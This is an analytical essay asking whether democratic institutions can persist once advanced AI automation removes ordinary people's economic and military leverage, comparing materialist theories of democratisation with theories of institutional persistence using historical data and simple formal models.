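# Can Democracy Outlast Its Material Foundations? Institutional Persistence and Material Leverage as Predictors of Regimes under Advanced AI

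## The question and the terms it needs

Mass democracy, in which nearly every adult can vote and governments leave office when they lose, is largely a product of the last 150 years. One long-standing explanation for its spread is that rulers in that period needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and conscripts, which gave those people bargaining power. Advanced AI may end much of that need, since machines could do most of the work and much of the fighting. Political scientists and economists already disagreed about how far political institutions depend on the conditions that produced them, and AI makes the answer much more important.

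Suppose a country's firms now produce most goods and services with hardly any employees, its army relies on drones, and its treasury gets its revenue from a few very large companies. The constitution hasn't changed. The courts still sit, elections are held on schedule, and every adult can vote. What kind of regime should we expect the country to have in ten years, and in a hundred?

The people of this country have lost their *material leverage*, which is the power a group has because others need its labour, taxes or fighting, or fear its ability to disrupt or revolt. *Material determinism* is the view that regime type tracks the distribution of economic and military leverage, at once or after a delay. If it is right, these people should sooner or later lose the vote, as they lost their jobs. The rival view emphasises *institutional persistence*, the tendency of political rules to survive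 after the conditions that produced them have changed. On this view, the vote may well last because parties, judges, officials and voters have all arranged their affairs around it.

### What counts as survival

Whether a democracy has survived depends first on what "democracy" means. The thinner definition requires contested elections with broad suffrage, and winners who actually govern. In *Democracy Report 2026*, the yearly survey from the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this electoral democracy and add that speech, media and civil society must be free enough to keep the contest reasonably level. Liberal democracy also requires a legislature and courts that can restrain the executive, and a rule of law that protects civil liberties equally.

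How far democracy has declined depends heavily on how it is defined. V-Dem counted 91 democracies, electoral and liberal together, in 2009 and 87 in 2025. Even that small loss is uncertain, because 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true figure for 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Over the same period, the number of liberal democracies fell by nearly a third, from 45 to 31. Democracy can therefore look resilient to someone who cares mainly about elections, but much less so to someone who cares about courts.

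The United States shows the same split within one country. Nord and colleagues moved it out of the liberal category for 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, after its score for legislative limits on the president fell by a third in one year. Its elections scored about as well as before. They mark the new classification as uncertain because the country might still belong in the higher group. American democracy therefore survived 2025 by the thin definition, but probably not by the liberal one.

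This report also distinguishes *backsliding* from *breakdown*. Backsliding is the erosion of democratic rules by an elected government, usually by legal steps. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) uses the word more broadly, for any state-led weakening of the institutions that sustain a democracy, including coups. But she finds that open-ended coups and crude election-day fraud have declined since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders remove the checks on their own office, has become more common. Breakdown is the point at which a country stops being a democracy by a stated measure.

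A country can backslide for years without breaking down. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025) lists 24 countries that have backslid in recent decades. Twelve broke down into electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. The other twelve, including Brazil, Poland and South Korea, remained electoral democracies, so a researcher who records only breakdowns would miss half of the cases. These classifications can change. V-Dem's list for 2025 puts Bolivia and North Macedonia, two of Kaufman's breakdowns, back among the electoral democracies, and puts Mexico, one of his survivors, just below the threshold.

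Both counts can miss capture. In a *captured democracy*, elections continue but economic policy serves an elite. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) derives this combination from a formal model. The citizens of the automated country might keep honest elections for a century and never get a say over who receives the income from the machines. A defender of persistence could call that survival while a determinist could say the theory predicted it, even if they agreed on every fact about the country. A good part of the published disagreement may also be about how to describe the same facts.

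### Power under the rules and power outside them

*De jure power* is power assigned by political rules, such as the vote. Election law gives a hospital cleaner's ballot the same weight as the hospital director's. *De facto power* is power a group holds through wealth, weapons or organisation, regardless of the rules. Train drivers have it when they can bring a city to a halt by striking. Driverless trains would end that power but leave the drivers' right to vote unchanged. AI raises the question of whether de jure power can last when a whole population loses the de facto power behind it.

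The American South after the Civil War is a discouraging precedent. According to Acemoglu and Robinson's *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006), abolition and the vote gave the freed slaves de jure power, but the old elite kept its economic resources, better education and ability to act together. After the last Northern troops left in 1877, that elite used literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote away. But the case is a limited guide. The freed slaves had held the vote for only a few years when opponents attacked it, so people had not had time to get used to it or form alliances to defend it. The elite also wanted cheap field labour, which gave it a strong reason to keep workers powerless. An elite that did not need workers might not bother to do this, or might have other reasons to.

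The "persistence" in that paper's title refers to a low-wage, repressive economic order that outlived a change in the political rules. The dispute about AI concerns the reverse case, in which political rules outlive a change in the economy.

### Why birth and survival can have different causes

The political scientist Dankwart Rustow opened *Transitions to Democracy* (1970) by asking separately what makes democracy possible and what makes it thrive. In *Sweden's Transition to Democracy* (1971), he called the first the genetic question (what brings a democracy into existence) and the second the functional question (what sustains one that already exists). He complained that his colleagues kept answering the functional question and assuming they had answered the genetic one.

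Rustow's example was Sweden, which at the start of the twentieth century had one of the most restrictive suffrage systems of any country with a representative constitution. By 1921 both men and women could vote. Rustow found no prior consensus in favour of democracy there, although many theorists held that democracy requires one. The first generation of conservatives thought democracy a danger, the next accepted it, some more willingly than others, and the politicians of the 1930s and 1940s took it for granted. Democracy itself had produced the agreement. If that is right, a regime can create some of the supports it later relies on, and those supports need not vanish when the original pressures do.

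A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two sets of causes can lie. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, followed 135 countries between roughly 1950 and 1990 and asked why rich countries are so often democratic. Either development creates democracies, or democracies arise for all sorts of reasons (a lost war, the death of a dictator) and then last longer where people are rich. Let *a* be the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy, and *b* the yearly chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship. If both stay constant, the share of countries that are democratic settles at

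*a* / (*a* + *b*).

In their data, *a* averaged about 2.1% a year. For democracies with incomes below $1,000 a head (in 1985 dollars), *b* was 12.5%, and for those above $5,000 it was about 0.23%. Even if *a* is the same everywhere, so that wealth plays no part in creating democracies, the formula gives democracy in 14% of the poor countries and 90% of the rich ones, so differences in survival are enough to produce the whole pattern.

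The actual *a* varied somewhat with income. The 1997 figures show dictatorships falling more often as incomes rose to about $6,000 and less often above that, although *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), by the same researchers and their colleagues, had called transitions to democracy random with regard to development. Income's effect on the survival of democracies is much larger than its effect on transitions to democracy.

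The same distinction matters when workers' leverage takes the place of income. If leverage only helps democracies arise, automation drives *a* towards zero and leaves *b* unchanged. At a *b* of 0.23%, about 98% of today's rich democracies would still stand after ten years and 79% after a hundred. New ones would hardly ever appear, so the total would shrink, but very slowly. But if leverage also keeps *b* low, the 0.23% figure can't be carried over to a world in which rich countries no longer need their workers, because it comes from one in which they did.

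The survival of democracies may have material causes of its own, so separating it from their birth does not settle the question in favour of persistence. Kaufman traces much of the strength of existing democracies to development, a large middle class and resources spread widely outside the state. Automation could reverse at least the last two. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that the needs of armies and employers helped democracies to arise, that better growth, success in war and better use of information helped them to last, and that AI threatens both sets of causes.

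### Six predictions

Each position has stronger and weaker versions, and critics tend to attack the strongest while defenders retreat to a weaker one. The strongest version of determinism holds that once the powerful no longer need the many, they stop sharing power within a few years. A weaker version allows a long lag, perhaps of generations, before institutions change. In the third version, the pressure comes from other countries. Democracies may keep their institutions purely out of attachment, but rivals that spend less on their citizens outgrow them or defeat them in war. Because this claim is about the population of states, a single surviving democracy does not refute it.

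On the other side, the extreme claim is that institutions stay as they are. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020), in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, call this "institutional stasis" and think it is more popular among scholars than it should be, since most institutions are constantly changing. The middle claim is *state dependence*, meaning that the chance of being a democracy tomorrow depends on being one today, other conditions being equal. The three economists favour path-dependent change, in which institutions keep changing but their past influences how they change. It rests on *path dependence*, a process in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely, so that reversal becomes harder. This claim is the easiest of the three to believe, but it gives the least assurance that democracy will last, because a path that begins in democracy can lead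 out of it.

If human labour and human soldiers lose most of their value, the six forms predict roughly the following for countries that start as democracies.

| Form of the view | After ten years | After a hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism: quick adjustment | Breakdowns are common, or elections decide little | Hardly any democracies remain |
| Determinism: long lag | Little visible change, perhaps more backsliding | Most have broken down or become captured |
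| Determinism: defeat by rivals | Intact at home, weaker abroad | Few remain, unless democracies compete as well as autocracies |
| Persistence: fixed institutions | No change | No change |
| Persistence: state dependence | Nearly all remain | Many remain, and few new ones appear |
| Persistence: path-dependent change | Rules shift, differently in each country | Regimes vary widely, with traces of where each began |

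The ten-year column is the one that evidence can reach soonest, and in it the long-lag form of determinism and the state-dependence form of persistence look almost alike. The likeness goes deeper than the table. Take *a* and *b* again, and let *p* be the probability that a given country is a democracy this year. Next year's probability is

*p* + (*a* + *b*)(*p*\* − *p*), where *p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

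A believer in persistence reads this as state dependence, since *p* next year depends heavily on *p* now. A determinist reads it as slow adjustment, in which present conditions set a target, *p*\*, and the country closes a fixed fraction of the gap between *p* and *p*\* each year. With the average rates in Przeworski and Limongi's data, half the gap closes in about 15 years. With their average *a* and the *b* of the richer democracies, it takes about 30. A statistical finding that a country's past regime predicts its present one is therefore good evidence against quick adjustment, but it doesn't help us choose between these two readings.

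An invented case in which workers lose their leverage in year zero shows why state dependence and lagged determinism are hard to tell apart in practice. Under state dependence, the yearly risk of democratic breakdown stays at 0.23% permanently. Under lagged determinism, it stays at 0.23% for 60 years, while people raised under the old order still run things, and then jumps to 5%. The two accounts therefore predict identical data for the first 60 years. A democracy has a 91% chance of surviving 40 years under either account, but its chance of surviving 100 years is 79% under state dependence and 11% under lagged determinism.

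More decades of the same kind of data would help only if they covered a period longer than the lag between a change in leverage and the resulting change in regime, and determinists don't have to say in advance how long that lag is. Better evidence would come from cases in which rules and leverage changed separately. A democracy imposed from outside should decay towards whatever local leverage supports if regimes only reflect past leverage, but it should tend to last if being a democracy has an effect of its own. West Germany and Japan after 1945 are the obvious candidates, though the occupiers also dismantled armies and, in Japan, broke up large landholdings, so leverage changed along with the rules.

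## Theories that tie regime type to economic and military leverage

Most writers who trace democracy to material causes try to explain how it arises, which is Rustow's genetic question. They often don't say what their theories imply for democracy once those causes are gone.

### Marx and the classes that wanted democracy

In the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, Karl Marx argued that a society's tools and skills shape who owns and controls production, and that law and politics rest on these property relations. He held that when this economic base changes, politics sooner or later changes too, but he gave no timetable.

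G. A. Cohen's *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) reads Marx's theory as a functional explanation, which explains a thing by its useful effects. Birds have hollow bones, for example, because hollow bones help them fly. Cohen argued that a society likewise has its particular state and laws because they stabilise its property relations, and has those property relations because they help production grow. This applies to the survival of a political order as well as its origins, since one that no longer stabilises property relations should give way. Jon Elster objected that Cohen gave no mechanism for removing an unsuitable state. Cohen replied that people can have good grounds for a functional explanation before they know how it works, as naturalists did before Darwin. That seems a fair defence of the logic, but without a mechanism nobody can estimate how long a political order will last once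 it stops serving its function.

Marx's theory is also not specifically about democracy. Capitalism has coexisted with monarchies, republics and military dictatorships, and Marx thought universal suffrage endangered it. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix 2023) quotes him writing in 1850 that the vote "forces the political rule of the bourgeoisie into democratic conditions", which help the bourgeoisie's enemies. If automation transforms property relations, the theory implies that politics will change to match, but it doesn't specify whether the new politics will include elections.

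Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) traces democracy in England, France and the United States to a commercial middle class that grew strong enough to break or absorb the landed aristocracy. In Germany and Japan, it argues, industrialists allied themselves with landlords who held peasants on the land by force, and the result was fascism. Moore's summary was "No bourgeois, no democracy." The theory mainly explains how democracies begin. It would predict a democracy's end only if the independent middle class disappeared or a dominant class like those landlords returned. The landlords also complicate the idea that being needed protects people. They opposed democracy partly because they needed cheap labour, so an elite's need for workers can be a reason to coerce them as well as a reason to bargain.

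*Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), by Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens, compares Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean and argues that organised workers played the leading role in democratisation. Capitalist growth weakened landlords and moved people into factories and cities, where they could form unions and parties. Those organisations then pressed for votes for everyone, while the middle classes often lost interest once they had the vote. In this theory, the balance of power between classes also matters after the transition to democracy. The main predictor is workers' capacity to organise, which automation directly weakens because people without jobs can't strike.

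Two later books give elites a larger part. Ruth Berins Collier's *Paths Toward Democracy* (1999) finds that workers' role varied widely. In several early European and South American episodes, politicians already inside the system widened the suffrage for their own purposes, while in others unions and labour parties mattered a lot. Daniel Ziblatt's *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017) compares what happened next in Britain and Germany. British Conservatives had a strong party organisation and could expect to win elections under a wide suffrage, so the old elite could accept democracy. German conservatives were weak and divided, and radicals captured their main party in the 1920s. If Ziblatt is right, democracy survives partly because the rich are confident they can win under its rules, and automation need not reduce that confidence. Rueschemeyer and the Stephenses had also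 found democracy safer where parties protected upper-class interests.

### A promise the rich could break

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites who feared revolution gave the poor the vote, rather than just money, because the poor would not trust the money to keep coming. In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. In most years a revolution would destroy everything worth taking, but occasionally a war or a slump makes it worthwhile for the poor to revolt. The rich can offer transfers in such a year, but everyone knows the transfers will stop when the danger passes. The vote lets the poor set taxes in calm years as well.

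Let *y* be a poor person's yearly income without transfers, *x* the largest yearly transfer the rich can make, and *q* the chance that any given year is a dangerous one. Let β be the weight people put on next year's income compared with this year's. In a dangerous year, the elite's promise is worth the same to a poor person as a steady yearly income of

*y* + *x*[1 − β(1 − *q*)],

while democracy is worth *y* + *x*. Suppose *y* is 100, *x* is 40, β is 0.95, and a revolution would bring each poor person 120 a year. If one year in ten is dangerous, the promise is worth about 106, so the poor would revolt. Democracy is worth 140, and it prevents the revolt. If *q* rises above 0.47, however, the promise is worth more than 120 and the rich can keep the vote to themselves.

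In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a poor majority that threatens the rich almost constantly gets welfare, while one that threatens them only occasionally gets the vote. They use this to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state under an oligarchy, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote. More leverage does not always lead to more democracy in this theory, but a majority with no leverage gets nothing from the rich.

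Acemoglu and Robinson draw their historical evidence from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The British prime minister Earl Grey introduced the reform bill of 1831 after years of riots, saying, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden's Conservatives gave way in November 1918, when labour protests looked to them like the start of a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that the American record is more mixed. They also attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changed values, arguing that women's votes did little to redistribute income from rich to poor. Their theory therefore explains little about how half the adult population gained the vote.

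Acemoglu and Robinson dispute the view that party competition drove reform. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 Reform Act and lost the 1868 election. The act also enlarged the electorate by 145% in the boroughs, where the party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong. Acemoglu and Robinson read this as damage limitation under pressure. These facts are decent evidence against simple vote-seeking, but they don't rule out Ziblatt's point that a well-organised party was strong enough to take the risk.

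The 2000 model doesn't address whether democracy survives, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the rich can't take back the vote once they have extended it. They concede in a footnote that coups happen, but say that excluding people brings relatively large losses once parties have formed. In later work, they drop the assumption that the vote is irreversible. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), regimes change more often in recessions, when both rich and poor lose less from turmoil. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), they say that democracy consolidates when elites lack a strong incentive to overthrow it. These versions predict the end of democracy only if the elite's gain from stopping redistribution rises above what it would lose from a coup.

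### Equality and capital that can leave

Carles Boix's *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) also starts from the fear of taxes. If the voter with the median income decides policy, that voter gains more from taxing the rich the further the median income falls below the average. *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman 2012) summarises Boix's argument that as inequality grows, the poor want democracy more and the rich fear it more, until the rich prefer to pay for repression. The rich fear democracy less when their capital is mobile, because voters who overtax a business that can move abroad lose the revenue. Landowners don't have this protection because they can't move their land. Acemoglu and Robinson differ slightly in expecting most transitions at middling inequality, because people in a very equal country have little reason to revolt.

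Boix applies this argument to whether democracies survive as well as how they emerge, so a large enough rise in inequality, or a fall in capital mobility, should endanger an existing democracy. Automation would probably raise inequality. Its effect on capital mobility is harder to predict, because software moves easily across borders but data centres and their power stations do not.

Boix's 2023 chapter traces inequality to technology, which determines the kind of worker most useful to capital. Early factories used unskilled workers, and labour's share of British national income fell from around 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845. Assembly lines needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. Average yearly pay in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to over $1,600 by 1924, and a prosperous working class made universal suffrage tolerable to the rich. Computers have since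 favoured highly skilled workers and increased inequality again. The obvious next step would be capital that needs hardly any workers, which looks bad for democracy on this account.

The interwar years don't fit this theory well, however. Boix counts 28 countries with competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War, but only 13 in 1940, although mass production was spreading in those decades. He also warns against a deterministic reading, since governments in rich countries have considerable room to compensate the losers. An automated country would presumably be very rich and so able to compensate them, but this leaves open the original question of whether its government would have a motive to do so.

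The statistical support is uneven. Boix found that countries where family farms held more of the land democratised more readily between 1850 and 1980, but his results for income inequality after 1950 were weaker. Haggard and Kaufman report that Ben Ansell and David Samuels found that rising income inequality made democratisation more likely, perhaps because it marked the rise of a new capitalist class. Christian Houle, using capital's share of manufacturing income from 1960 to 2000, found no relation to transitions to democracy but found that a high capital share made democratic breakdown more likely. Boix's theory therefore has somewhat better support as an account of whether democracies survive than of how they begin.

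### Soldiers and votes

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that social inequality depends on the *military participation ratio*, the proportion of a population that the state uses for war. In his account, rulers must treat ordinary people better when weapons and tactics require many soldiers, so inequality falls, but it grows when a few expensive warriors decide battles. Extending this theory from inequality to elected government takes a further step. Imperial Germany, for example, had a conscript army and let all men over 25 vote, but its parliament could not appoint ministers.

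Later writers supplied the step by arguing that states granted the vote in exchange for conscription. Von Knebel cites Onorato and colleagues, who found that leaders could raise large armies more easily if they extended political rights at the same time. In Ticchi and Vindigni's version, the problem is again trust. A man who risks his life wants a reward that the state can't cancel after victory, and the vote is harder to cancel than a pension.

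The theory that governments granted the vote in exchange for military service works best for the suffrage reforms clustered around the two world wars. It does not easily explain Sweden, which was neutral in the First World War but still democratised at the end of it. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the Swedish reform to economic crisis and fear of events in Russia and Germany, so the war may have contributed without any such exchange. The theory explains how democracy begins. To predict its end, the theory would also have to assume that governments withdraw the vote once they no longer expect to need mass armies, but most rich democracies gave up mass armies decades ago and have kept the vote.

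### How many transitions fit

All these bargains involve people making particular decisions for particular reasons, so historians' accounts of actual transitions can show whether they happened. Haggard and Kaufman reconstructed who did what in every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets, which list 65 and 57 transitions. They classified a transition as involving distributive conflict if poorer groups, or organisations acting for them, had mobilised and threatened the rulers, and if the rulers then seemed to compromise or leave because repression was becoming harder to sustain.

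By this test, distributive conflict played some part in 55% of the transitions in one dataset and 58% in the other. They coded generously, counting Niger, for example, even though the protests there came mainly from a union of 39,000 civil servants and a student union whose members made up about 6% of school-aged people. Without such ambiguous cases, the shares fall to 29% and 35% (the article's text gives about 31% for the latter, but its counts give 20 of 57). About three-quarters of transitions in the third of countries with the most unequal incomes involved distributive conflict, although Boix, like Acemoglu and Robinson, expects repression in such countries.

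Elsewhere the pressure came from abroad or from rivals within the elite. American troops decided the outcome in Panama in 1989, and in Paraguay that year a general overthrew the dictator he had served. Other rulers gave up power because they felt safe doing so. Chile's military government gave itself senate seats and a continuing supervisory role before it left. Haggard and Kaufman suggest that weak pressure from below may have made such exits easier, since an elite that doesn't fear the poor can expect to control what follows. On that view, low leverage sometimes helps democracy begin, although the elite may capture it.

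A defender of the threat theory could reply that rulers often act before a crowd gathers. Haggard and Kaufman counted such potential threats only where there had been recent mass mobilisation, because otherwise almost any case would qualify. That rule is sensible, but it will miss some rulers who acted in anticipation of unrest. The defender could also say that the theory describes nineteenth-century Europe better than the years around the Soviet collapse, but Haggard and Kaufman point out that Acemoglu and Robinson stated it in general terms. Haggard and Kaufman's *Dictators and Democrats* extended the comparison to 78 transitions and 25 reversions since 1980, and still found only a limited role for inequality.

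*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examines every democratisation since 1800 and finds that in more than two-thirds, rulers seem to have been trying to prevent democracy but made mistakes that led to it. Theories in which rulers share power deliberately, whether to prevent revolution, motivate soldiers, provide public goods or outbid rivals, together fit up to about a third of cases. A working paper with the same title (Treisman, 2017) describes common mistakes, such as calling elections or starting wars and losing them, ignoring unrest until it overthrew the ruler, beginning limited reforms and losing control of them, or picking a successor who turned out to be a democrat. The classification depends on judging what rulers intended, which is hard. Treisman's online appendix (2020) includes a validation exercise on 14 randomly chosen cases.

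This weakens the claim that elites calculate carefully more than the claim that leverage matters. A ruler who ignores unrest and falls has made a mistake, but the mistake brought him down because the crowd was strong. Treisman accepts that some rulers had no choice. In *Democracy by Mistake*, an essay for general readers in Asterisk, he describes an Ecuadorian president forced to resign by strikes and street protests during the Great Depression. If machines did the work and guarded the rulers, rulers could make many of the same mistakes and stay in power. They would still be threatened by a lost election or a successor who secretly favoured democracy, neither of which depends on anyone's labour.

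### Competition between states

If competition decides which states survive, institutions may spread without elites planning it. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, made an argument of this kind about sovereign territorial states, which standardised things like weights and measures, grew richer, and could fight better than rival forms of organisation. *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) applies the idea to technology and people's welfare. A state that falls too far behind its rivals risks defeat, so states can't organise themselves however they like. A new technology changes which forms of organisation are competitive, and if the strongest new form treats people badly, states may have to adopt it even though everyone was better off before.

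Their ancient example is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze made good weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and power became concentrated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and as massed foot soldiers replaced the chariot elite, power spread and economic inequality fell. Boix's *Political Order and Inequality* (2015) also treats the materials of weapons as a cause of political institutions. The shift from bronze to iron shows how a technology could either concentrate or spread power, but iron weapons did not necessarily bring democracy. Assyria conquered much of the Near East with iron-armed infantry under an absolute king.

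Selection mainly explains why a type of regime lasts and spreads, whatever first brought it into being. It predicts the end of democracy only if autocracies gain a lasting advantage in wealth or war and competition is fierce enough to punish the losers. Von Knebel cites research that found democratisation raised income per head by about 20%, which is the sort of advantage AI would have to cancel. *Technological change and the international system*, which covers two centuries, reports that countries adopt technology faster when power is spread among more states. That supports the claim that rivalry forces states to take up new tools, but it doesn't show that they must change their regimes to use them. Conquest has also been rare since 1945, so a democracy could now fall far behind without ceasing to exist.

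### The missing premise

Democracy can survive for different reasons than it arose. Even if the leverage theories correctly explain how democracies arose, it does not follow that democracy will end once rulers no longer need or fear most people. That conclusion also assumes that leverage is necessary to keep democracy, because nothing else would stop those with economic and military power from ending it.

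In terms of costs, an elite will try to end democracy if

gain from ending it > cost imposed by people's leverage + cost imposed by everything else.

"Everything else" includes courts, parties, disobedient officials, divisions among the rich, and any attachment the elite has to the rules. If automation reduces the leverage term to almost nothing, the determinist must still show that the elite's gain from ending democracy exceeds this remaining term, and a theory of how democracy began doesn't estimate either. The gain could rise, because voters could tax the enormous income that machines produce. It could also fall for an elite like Moore's landlords, who wanted to control people mainly for their labour.

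Acemoglu and Robinson's own theory requires the remaining term to be fairly large. The poor accept the vote in place of revolution because they expect it to last through years in which they pose no threat. If the rich could cancel it as soon as the danger passed, it would be worth no more than the promise of money. The numerical example can show roughly how durable it has to be. Drop the assumption that the vote is permanent, give it a constant yearly risk *d* of being lost for good, and suppose that the threat of revolution never returns. The poor still prefer the vote if its extra income, added up over the future, at least matches what they would gain from revolution:

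40 / [1 − 0.95(1 − *d*)] ≥ 20 / (1 − 0.95).

This holds if *d* is below about 5.3%, so the vote must have an expected life of at least 19 years. These numbers are invented, but the general result doesn't depend on them. The bargain makes sense only if the vote outlasts the threat by a considerable time, though it need not last a century.

Haggard and Kaufman's data on breakdowns also bear on the missing premise. They attribute four of the 19 reversions to autocracy between 1980 and 2000 in one dataset, and eight of 20 in the other, to elites resisting redistribution. More often, soldiers or politicians fought each other, or a challenger exploited discontent shared across classes. So democracies did not usually end because an elite took power back from the masses. This is only limited reassurance, because workers could still strike in those years, and that may have led some elites to leave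 democracy alone.

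## Theories of why institutions outlast their causes

If people lose their leverage, democracy's survival depends on other obstacles to ending it. Historical institutionalists, political scientists who study how institutions develop over decades or centuries, look for these obstacles in habits, organisations and past investments. Game theorists look for them in citizens' expectations that other citizens will resist a ruler who breaks the rules. Automation threatens the second kind of obstacle much more directly than the first.

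### What starts an institution and what keeps it going

In *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe separated the circumstances that start an institution from the process that reproduces it year after year. The original circumstances don't have to recur, because the institution's existence in one year helps cause its existence in the next. Suppose a king founds a university to train his clerks. Centuries later there is no king and nobody needs the clerks, but the university owns land, its graduates give it money, and its professors appoint new professors.

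Stinchcombe's distinction resembles Rustow's between genetic and functional questions, but it counts as persistence only cases where the institution helps produce whatever sustains it. Przeworski and Limongi found that democracies last longer in rich countries. That pattern qualifies only if democracy also helps make countries rich. If the wealth comes from elsewhere, it is an outside support that someone could remove.

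### Increasing returns

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, describes several processes that could sustain an institution after its original causes are gone. Four of them can make an institution path-dependent: set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. Pierson takes these four from the economist Brian Arthur, who used them to explain how one technology can shut out its rivals. Douglass North had applied them to institutions before Pierson did.

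Set-up costs protect established parties, because a new party has to recruit candidates, open branches and find donors before it wins a seat. Ambitious politicians often find it easier to take over an old party. Pierson cites Lipset and Rokkan's work on Europe, where old social conflicts produced parties that survived for generations. He also cites Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. But only ten were still above it in the late 1990s, so her count is evidence of slow decline as well as endurance.

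Courts benefit from learning, since judges and lawyers spend years mastering a body of law, and their knowledge would lose much of its value if the government replaced that law. They also benefit from coordination. A judgment is useful to the winner because banks, police officers and land registrars will act on it, and each of them does so partly because the others do.

Elections rely heavily on adaptive expectations, meaning people adjust to what they think others will do and so help bring it about. A losing party that expects another election in four years spends its money preparing for it. A general asked to join a coup has to guess what the other officers will do, and if he thinks they will stay in barracks, he probably will too.

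Pierson thinks these effects are stronger in politics than in markets. A firm with a bad product loses customers to a competitor, but citizens can't easily switch to a competing constitution. Politicians who reform a system bear the burden now, while their successors enjoy the benefits. Constitutions are also hard to amend, often because their writers wanted to constrain opponents who might win later.

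Few of these processes require citizens to be workers or soldiers, so they could plausibly sustain democracy after automation. But Pierson also describes increasing returns to authority. People in office can change the rules in their own favour, which makes it easier to change them again, so a small advantage can grow into a large one. That process would entrench the owners of the machines just as readily. AI could also make it easier to switch institutions. If software can draft a new legal code and staff the ministries that apply it, people's accumulated expertise in the old system protects it less.

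### Early chance and later lock-in

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with the Pólya urn, a model from probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each random draw, the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour. The table follows an urn in which the first three draws happen to be red.

| Draws so far | Balls in the urn | Chance that the next draw is red | Chance that red has the majority in the long run |
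|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 red, 1 black | 50% | 50% |
| Red | 2 red, 1 black | 67% | 75% |
| Red, red | 3 red, 1 black | 75% | 88% |
| Red, red, red | 4 red, 1 black | 80% | 94% |

Three reds in a row happen in one urn out of four, and three blacks are just as likely. So two urns that start out identical can be heading for opposite results after three draws. Later draws hardly change the share of red balls. The first red raised it from 50% to 67%, but in an urn with 50 red balls out of 100, another red raises it only to 50.5%.

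The rules that reproduce an institution can change, while the urn's rule is fixed. Suppose an urn holds 80 red balls and 20 black when a new rule makes every draw, whatever its colour, add a black ball. Red keeps its majority for another 59 draws and then loses it for good. Its accumulated lead delays the loss but does not prevent it. Automation would affect democracy in this way if the process that reproduces democracy depends on leverage. If the process depends on something else, the old rule still applies and democracy remains the likely outcome.

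The early draws correspond to what historical institutionalists call *critical junctures*. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) describes long periods of stability interrupted by short phases in which much larger changes become possible. It defines these phases by their contingency, meaning that people's choices are far more likely than usual to affect the outcome, although they may choose to leave things as they were. The arrival of machines that can replace most workers might well be such a phase. If so, breakdown rates from quieter decades, such as the 0.23% yearly risk in rich democracies, would be a poor guide to it.

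### Democracy as a shared expectation

In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by being the only one to change. Democracy is *self-enforcing* if following its rules is an equilibrium for everyone who could break them. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) applies this idea to how citizens police their rulers. Citizens can stop a ruler who violates their rights only if enough of them act together.

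In a simplified version of the problem with invented numbers, a ruler has cancelled an election, and two groups, A and B, must each decide whether to resist. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 2. If both resist, the ruler falls and each group recovers rights worth 8. Otherwise the ruler survives and each group has only 2. The ruler gets 10 by surviving and 0 by falling, and would have had 4 by holding the election.

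| | B resists | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A 6, B 6, ruler 0 | A 0, B 2, ruler 10 |
| **A stays home** | A 2, B 0, ruler 10 | A 2, B 2, ruler 10 |

Two groups will both resist a ruler if each expects the other to, and a ruler who knows this holds the election. But if each expects the other to stay home, neither resists and the ruler takes everything. The same people with the same weapons can therefore end up with democracy or dictatorship, depending on what they expect of each other. Group A resists if it thinks B has more than a one-in-three chance of joining in. A history of successful resistance can sustain that belief, so a country's past affects its regime even if its leverage is no greater than its neighbour's.

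In Weingast's game, the ruler can attack one group and leave the other alone. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, explains that the second group might resist anyway because it expects that if it deserts the first, nobody will help when the ruler attacks it later.

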